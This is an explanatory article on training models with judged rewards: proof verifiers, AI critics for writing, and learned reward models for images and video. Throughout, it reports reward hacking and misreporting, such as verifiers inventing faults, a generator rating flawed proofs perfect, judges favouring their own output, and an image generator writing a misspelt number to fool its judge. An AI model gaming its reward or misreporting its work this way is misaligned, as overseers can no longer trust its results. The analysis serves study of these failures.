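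A program can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, so the reward is measured. Google's AlphaProof worked this way and reached silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. But mathematicians mostly write in ordinary language, and DeepSeek wanted its model to do the same. A person or a model then has to interpret each proof, so the reward is judged.

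### Training the verifier

DeepSeek collected 17,503 problems from the website Art of Problem Solving, many of them from olympiads. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them several times. Mathematicians then scored a random sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw got 0.

The verifier is a language model that reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution, then lists the faults it finds and gives a score. It trains by reinforcement learning on the reward

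1 − |verifier's score − mathematician's score|

so a verifier that gives 0.5 to a proof the mathematicians scored 0 earns 0.5. This is a measured reward, since a program only has to compare two numbers. The human judgment came earlier, when the mathematicians wrote down their scores.

The formula rewards a verifier for giving the right score even if it invents the fault that justifies it. Suppose a proof fails at its fourth step and the mathematicians gave it 0. A verifier that misses this error but reports a nonexistent division by zero in the second step also gives 0 and earns the full reward. Training on this reward therefore doesn't discourage invented faults, and a generator that revises a proof to repair them won't fix the real error.

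DeepSeek added a second judge to fix this, the meta-verifier, which checks the verifier's analysis. Mathematicians scored a set of analyses 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the faults listed in each analysis were real and justified the score it gave the proof. DeepSeek trained the meta-verifier to predict these scores and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so a correct verdict with an invented reason gets little or no reward.

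On proofs kept out of training, the average quality score of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its proof scores stayed the same. The meta-verifier that produced these quality scores had also supplied the reward, so part of the rise could come from analyses that satisfy it without being better.

A later experiment gives some independent support for training a verifier on its reasons as well as its verdicts. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained one verifier only on its verdicts and another on both. A meta-verifier compared the second verifier's reasons with experts' written analyses. The first verifier rejected 67.3% of invalid proofs and the second 72.1%. The test had only 94 proofs, valid and invalid together, so the difference could be due to chance.

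Rewarding only the verdict can also damage the verifier's writing. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProofVerifier*, point out that even random verdicts are right about half the time, so training can reinforce garbled reasoning that happens to end in the right verdict. In the runs they inspected, repeated phrases and loops appeared first, and the writing often broke down severely within the next 5 to 10 training steps. They added another AI judge that withholds the reward from such text.

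### What the generator earns

DeepSeek next trained a generator to write proofs, with the verifier's score as its reward. When asked to assess its own proof in the same answer, the generator tended to call it correct even where the verifier easily found flaws. DeepSeek therefore made honest self-assessment part of the reward:

reward = 0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the generator's own score for it, and m is the verifier's score for the generator's written self-assessment. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of zero. When m is 1, the rewards are as follows.

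| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A flawed proof thus earns 0.24 if the generator reports the flaw and 0 if it rates the proof perfect. The prompt also contains a warning: "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!" The reward for reporting flaws matters most on problems the model can't solve. If all eight attempts at a problem fail and two report their flaws, those two earn 0.24 and the others earn 0. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the two get an advantage of +1.73, the same as if they had been the only correct proofs among the eight.

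But the formula compares the generator's score for its own proof with the verifier's score, not with whether the proof is correct. If the verifier misses a flaw and gives the proof 1, the generator gets a reward of 0.76 for reporting the flaw and 1 for rating the proof perfect. The reward trains the generator to predict the verifier's score, which amounts to honesty only where the verifier is right.

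Shao and colleagues report no comparison of training with and without the self-assessment term. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA system trained with a reward that largely copies DeepSeek's but omits this term. The system still earned a gold-medal score at the 2026 olympiad, so the term isn't essential for results at that level.

### Repeated checks in place of human labels

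As the generator improves, its mistakes become harder to spot, and the verifier needs new examples to keep up. Marking them by hand takes mathematicians longer and longer. DeepSeek replaced the mathematicians with repeated checks:

1. The verifier analyses a new proof many times, independently.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a fault, several meta-verifications check it, and the analysis counts only if most of them agree.
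3. If enough valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, that score becomes the proof's label.
4. If no reported fault survives, the label is 1. In unclear cases, DeepSeek discards the proof or sends it to a mathematician.

Analysing a proof many times reduces the chance of missing a subtle error. If one analysis spots the error 20% of the time, eight independent analyses all miss it 17% of the time, and 64 all miss it less than once in a million. More analyses also produce more false alarms. If each analysis of a correct proof has a 5% chance of reporting a fault that isn't there, 64 independent analyses will report at least one for 96% of correct proofs. The meta-verifications remove most of these false alarms if they are reliable, and judging whether a reported fault is real is easier than finding one.

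In the last two rounds of training, this procedure supplied all the new labels. DeepSeek says the labels agreed well with experts' judgments but gives no figure. Yang, Wang and colleagues used a simpler method, which keeps a label only if five judgments from three models agree. They found 94.3% agreement with people on the batches they accepted.

The arithmetic doesn't hold when the checks tend to miss the same errors. Moshkov and colleagues describe a proof that relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample refuted its conclusion. Three versions of NVIDIA's model each graded the proof eight times, and it received full marks all 24 times.

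### Results from mathematicians and from the verifier

DeepSeek evaluated some results with mathematicians and others with the same verifier that had trained the model.

| Test | Graded by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | Mathematicians | 5 of 6 problems solved |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | Mathematicians | 4 of 6 solved, part of another |
| Putnam 2024, for US and Canadian undergraduates | Mathematicians | 118 of 120 points; the best student had 90 |
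| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | Mathematicians | Ahead of Google's gold-medal model on the easier half, close to it on the harder half |
| 91 problems at the level of China's national school league | DeepSeek's verifier | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects |
| 31 problems proposed for IMO 2024 | DeepSeek's verifier | Scores rose as the model revised its proofs more often |

The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini is the weakest of these. DeepSeek trained its own model, but not the other two, to score well with that verifier, so any mistakes in the verifier's grading probably favour DeepSeek.

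The human grades are much better evidence, because the people who checked the proofs did not supply the scores used in the final training rounds. However, these were not official contest grades. The contest problems had also been public for months before DeepSeek released the model, so its training data may have included some of the solutions.

### Training and search

The contest scores also depend on a large search. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and analysed each of them 64 times. It paired each of the best 64 proofs with eight analyses, preferably ones that reported faults, and wrote a revised proof for every pair. It repeated this for up to 16 rounds, which could produce more than 8,000 proofs, but stopped early if a proof passed all 64 analyses. The verifier was thus used both to supply the reward in training and to guide which proofs to keep and repair during the search.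 DeepSeek published no expert grades for single attempts at these contests, so its results don't show how much each use contributed to the scores.

NVIDIA's experiments come closer. Moshkov and colleagues trained one copy of Nemotron 3 Ultra, the company's large open model, by reinforcement learning on about 9,600 proof problems. They trained another copy to imitate proofs and analyses from a newer DeepSeek model. Each version then wrote, checked and revised its own proofs for 30 problems worth 210 points in total. A jury of three outside models, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, graded the results.

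| | Original model | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted proofs, search round 1 | 34 | 47 | 70 |
| Accepted proofs, search round 8 | 145 | 152 | 147 |
| Best available proof for every problem | 162 | 180 | 165 |

Reinforcement learning added 18 points to the final result, and imitation added 3. Search appears to have added over 100 points for the original model. But in the first two rows, a problem counts only once the model's own strict verifier has accepted a proof, so a good early proof that took several rounds to pass is counted as a gain from search. The 18 points may also partly reflect better checking, since each version judged its own proofs.

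A much smaller model also gained from both reinforcement learning and search. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to imitate DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs, then applied reinforcement learning with a 20-billion-parameter judge that scored proofs from 0 to 7 against rubrics. The model scored 40% on IMO-ProofBench in single attempts and 57% when it could use up to 2 million tokens per problem. Its benchmark scores rose during reinforcement learning, so the judged reward helped apart from any gain from search.

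### How strict a verifier should be

A search that stops at the first accepted proof has to avoid accepting a wrong one. NVIDIA's team tested verification on 300 proofs, most of them difficult, and counted a proof as correct if the jury gave it full marks. When two versions of the model judged each proof eight times and all 16 judgments had to be favourable, they accepted only 1.1% of the wrong proofs but rejected 81.3% of the correct ones. Accepting a proof with 14 favourable judgments raised the share of wrong proofs accepted to 17%. NVIDIA chose unanimity because the search can still return to a correct proof that the verifiers have rejected.

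In *MaxProof*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also built their verifier to accept few wrong proofs. They used it for reinforcement learning, and their model scored 35 of 42 points on IMO 2025 with the help of search.

A strict verifier is also harder to exploit in training, though training the verifier itself brings a risk. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) used a small trained verifier to check final answers in mathematics. After about 450 steps of reinforcement learning, the training score had diverged widely from GPT-4o's reference score. No such gap appeared when the verifier was the same model without the verifier training, or a fixed set of rules. In NVIDIA's proof training, by contrast, the training score and GPT-5.5's grades on 133 other problems both rose. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) still ranks learned verifiers below checks that a program can run, because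 their reliability rests on experience rather than a guarantee.

### The 2026 olympiad

AI systems scored full marks at the IMO in July 2026. The model dots-note-3.0, from the Chinese social media company RedNote (Xiaohongshu), scored 42 out of 42, as Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. Huawei also announced a perfect score, according to GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks. An investor who tried the problems on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI reported full marks for all four.

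NVIDIA's entry scored only 30, one point above the threshold for gold, but we can learn more about judged rewards from it because the company published its training method and data. The official graders gave full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. NVIDIA's own verifiers had estimated about 32 points, and so did the jury of rival companies' models when it graded the proofs afterwards. The extra points came entirely from the two problems the system had failed. Moshkov and colleagues call this a shared blind spot, and it means the jury's grades in their other experiments may also be slightly too high.

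### What OpenAI and Google have disclosed

OpenAI and Google both scored 35 points on IMO 2025 with proofs written in ordinary language. Google entered officially, and the olympiad's coordinators graded its proofs. OpenAI tested its model separately and had three former medallists grade each proof.

Neither company has explained what scored the proofs during training. *google and openai get 2025 imo gold* reproduces a statement by Alexander Wei of OpenAI, who wrote that progress on long proofs required "going beyond the RL paradigm of clear-cut, verifiable rewards". Willison quotes another part, in which Wei credits general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation at test time. The statement suggests a judged reward, but Wei doesn't say whether people, a reward model or a trained verifier supplied it. Google disclosed that its model explored several solutions in parallel and had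 access to selected mathematical problems and solutions, according to heise's *OpenAI and Google win gold at the Math Olympics*.

Official grading doesn't fill this gap. According to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organisation could not validate the companies' methods or how much computation they had used.

Formally checking a proof also doesn't show what reward trained the model that wrote it. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. Both came with versions for Lean, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). A proof that passes Lean is correct, but a model could write one whether it was trained entirely on an AI judge's opinions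 or on Lean's verdicts.

### Whether checking is easier than proving

Silver and Sutton's ceiling applies only if the evaluator can't recognise a better strategy. Proofs should suit judged rewards, because a reader can often follow an argument they would never have found. In DeepSeek's training, the generator starts each round as a copy of the verifier and then learns from that verifier's scores. If the generator improves at proving during the round, it becomes a better prover than the verifier that scores it. DeepSeek doesn't publish expert grades from before and after a round, so the size of any such gain is unknown.

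However, language models can find proofs hard to check. Kong and colleagues had experts examine 888 proofs written by models and asked other models to judge them. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% of the valid proofs but rejected only 38% of the invalid ones. For GPT-5.5 at its highest setting, the figures were 79% and 73%. The researchers chose proofs that an AI verifier was unsure about, so these rates are worse than they would be on ordinary proofs. Across 11 models, skill at proving correlated strongly with rejecting invalid proofs (0.78) but only weakly with judging proofs well overall (0.21).

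Their own verifier is the best evidence that an evaluator can be a much weaker prover than the models it judges. It began as a 35-billion-parameter model that scored 27% on undergraduate proof problems, where GPT-5.5 scored 64.5%. The researchers trained it on about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 repaired proofs. On the 94 test proofs, it accepted 81% of the valid ones and rejected 77% of the invalid ones, while GPT-5.5 accepted 63% and rejected 80%. Some of the test problems may have appeared in its training with different proofs, which would have helped it. The researchers didn't train a generator against this verifier, so nobody knows how accurate it would remain if they did.

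Expert labels were essential to both this verifier and DeepSeek's, but they also bring problems. Mahdavi and colleagues studied a large public set of expert-graded proofs in which the graders were right an estimated 90% of the time. They tested a crude rule under which a proof counted as wrong if the problem mentioned a triangle, and otherwise as right only if the text contained a line of dashes. The rule was correct 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. It worked because models often fail at geometry and OpenAI's stronger models often separated sections with dashes. A verifier trained on such labels could learn the same shortcuts.

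When Mahdavi and colleagues trained a judge on this set, it became much better at grading proofs from other contests. But when it graded solutions to problems with known final answers, the ones it accepted were hardly more likely to be right than before training. They suspect it had mostly learned to notice poor style, such as missing justifications, and had improved little at following the mathematics.

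*LeanPRM* (2026) replaces the experts with a formal checker. It labels a proof correct only if a Lean version compiles and a reviewing model confirms that the ordinary-language steps match the Lean version. Graders' mathematical mistakes can therefore no longer cause a proof to be labeled correct, though the reviewing model can still be wrong about the match.

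## Writing and open-ended chat graded by AI critics

Nobody can verify that a story is good the way a mathematician can verify a proof, and experienced editors disagree about how a paper should open. A developer who trains a model on such tasks has to decide whose taste to reward. Since 2025, several developers have chosen an AI model's taste, sometimes that of the model being trained. They have often used AI judges to evaluate the trained model as well.

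### Kimi K2 ranks its own answers

In July 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. On its Kimi website, Moonshot gives mathematics and competition programming as typical tasks with verifiable rewards, and writing a research report as a task usually considered to have none. For creative writing and open-ended questions, Moonshot used what it calls a self-critique rubric reward. K2 writes several answers to a prompt, then acts as the critic, comparing the answers in pairs and ranking them.

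The critic ranks answers using rubrics. The core rubrics favor a clear and relevant answer, natural conversation, and an objective tone without flattery. To prevent reward hacking, two prescriptive rubrics forbid opening with a compliment to the user or the question and including any sentence that explains why the answer is good. Moonshot's staff wrote further rubrics for particular kinds of prompt. Some rubrics can be mandatory, but the critic may weigh the others against its own preferences, so the ranking depends partly on unwritten preferences.

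K2 first learned to judge from collections of preference data, before reinforcement learning began. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot kept updating the critic with K2's latest answers to tasks that have checkable results. For example, if K2 writes two solutions to an equation and a program finds that only one is right, the critic can learn to prefer that one. These updates keep the critic's training current as K2's writing changes. The Pong agent went wrong in 2017 because its training lacked such updates. Moonshot also expects the critic's better judgment to carry over to tasks without an answer key. That is plausible for some faults. A critic that has become better at spotting a contradiction in a proof may well spot one in an essay, but there is no obvious reason it should become better at telling a dull ending from a moving one.

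For each answer, K2's training minimises

( r − r̄ − τ · log( π(y|x) / π_old(y|x) ) )²

where r̄ is the average reward of the answers to that prompt, π_old is the policy that wrote them, and τ controls the size of the change. The expression is zero when the new probability is exp( (r − r̄)/τ ) times the old one. With τ at 0.1, an answer that scores 0.2 above average should become 7.4 times as probable, and one that scores 0.02 above average only 1.2 times. GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, can push equally hard in both cases.

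However, a ranking can bring the problem back. If an answer's reward is the share of the other answers it beats, the best of four answers gets 1 and the worst gets 0, whether the best is far better than the worst or only has one fewer clumsy phrase.

Moonshot also set a length limit for each type of task and penalised longer answers, which should reduce the padding that judges often reward. For creative writing, it made K2's choice of words more random early in training to give the critic more varied answers to rank. It reduced the randomness later.

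On Arena-Hard v2.0, a benchmark with an AI judge, K2 won 85.0% of its creative-writing comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the next best of the seven models Moonshot compared, at 72.8%. On difficult general prompts, K2 won 54.5% and Claude Opus 4 won 59.7%. Moonshot published no comparison of K2 with and without the self-critique reward, so we can't tell from these results how much the critic contributed.

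Moonshot acknowledges that K2 may sound more certain than it should as a side effect of its rubrics, which penalise disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong" and favour a single decisive answer when the user asks for a recommendation. InstructGPT, by contrast, sometimes hedged when the question didn't call for it, because OpenAI had told its labellers to reward humility.

### Training the rubric writer and the judge together

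A critic can also be trained on preferences recorded in advance. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter Qwen models as a pair, which they call Rubric-ARM. One model writes a rubric for a prompt, and the other, the judge, uses the rubric to choose between two answers. Both receive a reward of 1 if the choice matches the recorded preference and 0 if it doesn't. The judge gets a further reward for setting out its reasoning in the required format.

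Suppose a prompt asks for a short note of condolence, and the preferred response in the data is a plain note rather than an ornate one. If the rubric writer lists rich vocabulary as a criterion, the judge will probably choose the ornate note, and the rubric writer will get no reward. If it lists brevity and sincerity instead, it will probably get a reward of 1. The rubric writer never sees the two notes, so it can't tailor the criteria to them.

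Xu and colleagues train one model at a time, starting with the judge, and keep the other frozen so that neither has to adapt to a model that is also changing. With the rubric fixed, the noise in the judge's updates comes only from its own choice and is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is its chance of being right. The rubric writer's updates have additional noise because each new rubric changes p. They prove that the rubric writer's updates are noisier than the judge's early in training, assuming the rubric writer's gradients are not too much smaller.

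The judges were tested on ten sets of paired answers. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each judge picked the answer marked as better. Rubric-RM is an earlier pair of models that learned the two jobs separately, by imitation. HelpSteer3 contains preferences from human annotators.

| Judge | Average of ten sets | Precise instructions | HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B, prompted to write and apply rubrics | 58.9 | 21.9 | 61.8 |
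| Rubric-RM | 70.1 | 34.4 | 67.0 |
| Rubric-ARM | 74.8 | 41.9 | 69.8 |
| Rubric-ARM, majority of five judgments | 76.2 | 46.2 | 71.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much larger model | 78.5 | 57.5 | 70.6 |

Joint training thus added 2.8 points on the human preferences, less than its average gain of 4.7.

Another comparison in the same tests suggests that rubrics help most when the prompt itself contains things to check. Xu and colleagues gave a small commercial Gemini model rubrics written by GPT-4.1 Mini. Its accuracy on precise instructions rose from 13.2% to 42.5%, but on one set of ordinary chats it fell from 89.6% to 79.6%, and on HelpSteer3 it hardly changed.

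When Xu and colleagues train a policy with Rubric-ARM, the policy writes one reference answer by always choosing its most probable next token, then samples several others at random. The judge compares each of these with the reference twice, once in each order. An answer earns 1 if it wins both times, 0 if it loses both, and 0.5 if the verdict depends on the order. Xu and colleagues report that policies trained this way improved consistently across six benchmarks. But a judge's high accuracy on fixed pairs doesn't guarantee a safe reward. Mahmoud and colleagues' two medical judges had similar agreement with experts, yet one was far easier to exploit.

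Criteria can also go out of date as the model overcomes old faults and acquires new ones. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Critic Falls Behind*, list three systems, EvoLM, EvoRubrics and DynamicRubric, that revise the criteria along with the policy. Their own system revises the model's harness (the instructions, tools and memory around it) rather than its parameters, so it isn't reinforcement learning, but it shows how criteria can be kept up to date. An AI judge checks each criterion against records of the agent's work without knowing whether the agent succeeded. The system drops criteria that don't help identify failures, sets aside criteria for faults that have disappeared, and restores them if the faults return.

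On tasks kept out of this process, a Qwen agent succeeded 53.7% of the time on average, compared with 49.2% for the best rival method and 44.2% for the original agent. With a second model, the new method scored 38.0% and its best rival 32.7%. Chen and colleagues accepted a change to the harness only if it raised the agent's score on a separate set of tasks. Someone who revises criteria for short stories has no comparable test.

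### AI judges' preference for AI writing

Researchers at Meta tested whether AI judges recognise good expert writing, and described the work in a September 2026 blog post, *Towards RL for Superhuman Text*. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) gives a detailed account. The researchers removed the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion from published computer-science papers and asked a model to write a replacement. A judge then compared the replacement with the original, with the two presented in both orders.

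In early tests the replacements were two or three times as long as the originals, so Meta asked the writing models to stay within about 15% of the original length. The judges still preferred the AI-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 each served as both writer and judge.

Rubrics made the preference stronger. When GPT-5.6 wrote criteria for each section and the judge scored against them, the AI-written section won every time. According to Meta, the criteria tended to reward breadth and surface fluency and to penalise deliberate omissions. The medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied similarly favoured inclusion. An author may leave a result out of an introduction because the reader can't understand it yet, but a judge working from a list of the paper's main points will count the omission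 as a fault.

These comparisons don't prove that the judges were wrong, because Meta assumed the expert's section was better and some published introductions are poor. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has firmer evidence because it graded work by hand. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work and found that models preferred their own output to better human work. Epoch's staff may be biased towards their colleagues' style, but they examined the work before judging which was better.

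More capable models may not be fairer judges. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability does not reduce self-preference and can make it worse. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* lists self-preference among judges' biases, along with difficulty evaluating answers to questions the judge can't solve.

If K2 gave its own writing a uniform bonus when ranking answers, this would do no harm in its training, because K2 wrote all the answers and each would get the same bonus. But a bias toward particular features of AI prose would not cancel out. If the critic ranks answers higher for neat lists and confident summaries, K2 will learn to write more of them. Meta's researchers had the same concern about any model trained to score well with the judges they had tested.

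### Revising rubrics until the expert wins

Meta's remedy is called Reinforcement Learning from eXpert-Aligned Rubrics, or RL-XAR. It changes the instructions that a model follows when it writes rubrics:

1. Collect passages by human experts and have a model write an alternative to each.
2. Generate rubrics and score both versions.
3. Revise the instructions for writing rubrics until the expert passages score higher.
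4. Train a writer by reinforcement learning against the resulting rubrics.
5. Repeat the process with the improved writer's passages, to find its remaining weaknesses.

In a preliminary test, the researchers used eight papers to revise the instructions and five to check them, with 52 sections in all. On the five checking papers, the average human score started 4.2 points below the model's, overtook it in the fourth round of revision, and was 2.76 points higher after seven rounds. The revised instructions therefore worked on papers that weren't used to revise them, though five papers from one field are a small sample.

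The procedure rewards a rubric for distinguishing expert passages from AI passages, which a rubric could do without measuring quality. Suppose the experts cite their own earlier work more often than the model does. A criterion that rewards such citations would favour the experts, and a writer trained on it would learn to add citations. Repeating the procedure on the new writer's passages may expose the flaw, because citations would no longer separate the two groups, but the revised rubric could reward some other irrelevant difference.

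The procedure also has a ceiling of the kind Silver and Sutton describe. If it assumes that the expert's passage is always better, it treats a rubric that correctly prefers an excellent AI passage as mistaken. The AI writer may still exceed the experts on individual criteria, but the revision step will keep changing the rubric to rank its passages below theirs.

For the full experiment, Meta trained Qwen3.5-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, on 2,243 sections from 561 papers. A larger Qwen model supplied the rewards, and GPT-5.6 graded the final results. Meta scaled the scores so that human writing gets 10. After two rounds of training, the best version of the trained model scored 9.60 on the least favourable of three learned rubrics.

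Results on other kinds of writing varied. For stories, training raised the score from 2.8 to 8.2, compared with 6.8 for the best of the leading models Meta tested. For Wikipedia articles, the score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 7.9 and two other leading models scored 7.2. Meta attributes the poor result partly to the limits of the Qwen judge that supplied the rewards. If GPT-5.6 also graded these articles, self-preference may have raised its score.

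Using GPT-5.6 for the final grades guards against mistakes that only the Qwen judge makes, but it can't reveal a fault in the rubrics, because both judges applied rubrics produced by the same procedure. Meta concedes that the rubrics are "still potentially biased towards our model".

### What human readers preferred

Jason Weston, one of the researchers, announced the work on X by writing "Claim: we've solved the AI slop problem (!)". As Novaknown points out, the human evidence for this is 38 judgments. In 18 of them, the researchers compared sections written for their own papers, without knowing which model wrote which, and preferred the trained Qwen writer to the untrained one 16 times. They found that the untrained model often tried to fit the whole paper into the introduction, while the trained one kept to what an introduction is for. In the other 20, readers compared stories and preferred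 the trained model 19 times.

Chance is an unlikely explanation. If the two models wrote equally well and the judgments were independent, one or the other would win at least 16 of 18 comparisons only about once in 760 tries. The main weakness is that readers compared the trained model only with the same model before training, which scored 2.8 out of 10 for stories on Meta's own scale. No reader compared it with the experts' original sections or a leading commercial model, so the judgments don't confirm the near-human quality that the 9.60 score implies. Researchers know best what the introduction to their own paper should contain, but these judges had also designed the training method.

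K2 had far more human readers. On LMSYS Arena, a website where people vote between two answers without knowing which models wrote them, it ranked first among open-weight models and fifth overall on 17 July 2025, after more than 3,000 votes. These votes show that people liked K2's answers, but they reflect the whole model, including its pretraining and its training on checkable tasks. Voting quickly on a chat answer also differs from reading a report carefully.

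Epoch has people grade AI models' work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the October edition of its test as 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% when held to the standards Epoch applies to people. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, and no model met the standard for an employee on any task. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so the index did not show the 17-point difference that people found by reading the work.

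## Image generators and robots rewarded by learned judges

Damage from a flawed reward is easier to spot in pictures and videos than in prose. Epoch's staff had to read the models' reports closely to find what was wrong with them, but anyone can see at a glance that a picture shows eight turtles instead of six. Images also directly test the old claim about sensors. A digital image is a grid of readings, one for each pixel, but no simple formula can determine from those readings whether the picture is beautiful or shows what the user asked for. A robot's camera has the same limitation.

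### How an image generator learns from a score

Most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at a time until a picture remains. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, treated each of these steps as an action, much as each token is an action for a language model. Only the finished picture earns a reward, and all the steps that led to it share that reward. If x₀ is the finished picture, xₜ the picture with t steps still to go, and c the prompt, the update follows

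E[ r(x₀, c) · Σₜ ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) ]

Each step draws a slightly cleaner picture from a normal distribution, so its probability is easy to calculate. As with language models, the algorithm never differentiates the reward r, so any scorer can supply it.

Black and colleagues tried several scorers on Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. One was the size of the compressed image file, a measured reward. Another was a small model trained on 176,000 human ratings to predict how attractive people will find a picture. For prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike", they used LLaVA, a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input). LLaVA described each picture, and the reward was the similarity between that description and the prompt.

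The pictures came to match the prompts much better. Before training, the generator had never managed to draw the dolphin on a bike, so training on that prompt alone would probably have taught it nothing. It improved because what it learned from other animals and activities carried over, so the judged reward did more than make the generator repeat its own lucky successes. Nearly all the pictures also became more like cartoons, which nobody had asked for. Black and colleagues suggest that the generator had mostly seen such scenes as cartoons, or that LLaVA recognises the contents of a cartoon more easily.

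### Eight turtles labelled as six

The researchers also trained the generator on prompts for a specific number of animals. It learned to write the number in the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One picture had the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. The misspelt label led LLaVA to identify six turtles, so the picture received a high reward.

Training on a measured reward also went wrong. The formula measured file size correctly throughout, but the generator rewarded for large files eventually produced meaningless noise, because noise is hard to compress. Black and colleagues had no automatic way to prevent either failure, so they looked through each model's saved versions and chose the last one from before the pictures deteriorated.

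By then, *ImageReward* (2023) had also introduced a general reward model for pictures, based on 136,892 comparisons from annotators who ranked images for 8,878 prompts. Black and colleagues trained a generator on this model's scores and used the attractiveness predictor as the reference score. For the prompt "four wolves in the park", the reference score began to fall within 25,000 scored pictures, a sign of overoptimization, though pictures from the generator at 20,000 still looked good.

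### What image reward models overlook

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) compares the pictures that the open image generator Janus-Pro made after training on different rewards. Training on scores from HPS, a model of human preferences, led to vivid, oversaturated pictures. An object detector, which gave high scores when it found the requested objects, led to simple scenes with the object in the middle. Under every reward, the generator still drew malformed things, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

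To find out why, the researchers collected 202 pairs of pictures in which people had marked one as malformed and the other as sound. HPS gave the sound picture the higher score in 53% of pairs, and the attractiveness predictor did so in 42%, which is worse than chance. ImageReward did best of the existing reward models, at 68% with ties counted as half. The object detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs. Training on HPS and the detector together helped only partly because neither reliably gives malformed objects lower scores.

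Hong and colleagues then added a vision-language judge that checks only for such faults, with a prompt tuned on about 200 labelled pictures. GPT-4o graded the results from 0 to 1.

| Reward for the 7-billion-parameter generator | Realism | Attractiveness |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| HPS and the fault judge | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Training with HPS as the only reward made this generator's images less realistic, but it raised the realism score of the 1-billion-parameter version from 0.36 to 0.45. The same reward can apparently help a weak generator and harm a better one. The realism scores come from another AI judge, which may miss some of the same faults as HPS.

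HPSv3, a newer preference model, has a similar problem. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) shows that a generator trained on it got high scores for attractive pictures that did not match details of the prompt. The paper proposes scoring pictures against explicit rules instead.

### Videos that scored higher and pleased people less

Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, trained NVIDIA's Cosmos2.5 video generator on VideoAlign, a reward model that scores visual quality, motion and agreement with the prompt, and in other runs on VBench, a set of automatic quality measures. They used two existing adaptations of GRPO, DanceGRPO and FlowGRPO. After 256 rounds of training, both had raised the reward, but in double-blind comparisons people consistently preferred the original model's videos. DanceGRPO's videos were garish and ignored parts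 of the prompt, while FlowGRPO's were blurry and jittery.

DanceGRPO achieved the highest average of VideoAlign's three scores, but its score for agreement with the prompt fell by 16% on videos made from text alone. The average hid this drop because the other two scores rose.

The researchers tried making FlowGRPO's KL penalty much stronger. The KL divergence levelled off, but noisy textures still appeared after longer training. They think this happened because the penalty compares the generator with its starting model on the generator's own half-finished videos. As training goes on, these videos become unlike anything the starting model learned from, so its predictions are a poor guide to what a normal video would look like. Small differences at each step also add up.

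Ye and colleagues instead kept training the generator on real videos while it learned from the reward. In simplified form, the loss is

loss = error in denoising real videos − advantage · log p(step the generator took)

In theory, the best policy is the same as under a KL penalty, except that the distribution of real videos replaces the starting model. In practice, the restraint comes from real footage, where the correct answer is known.

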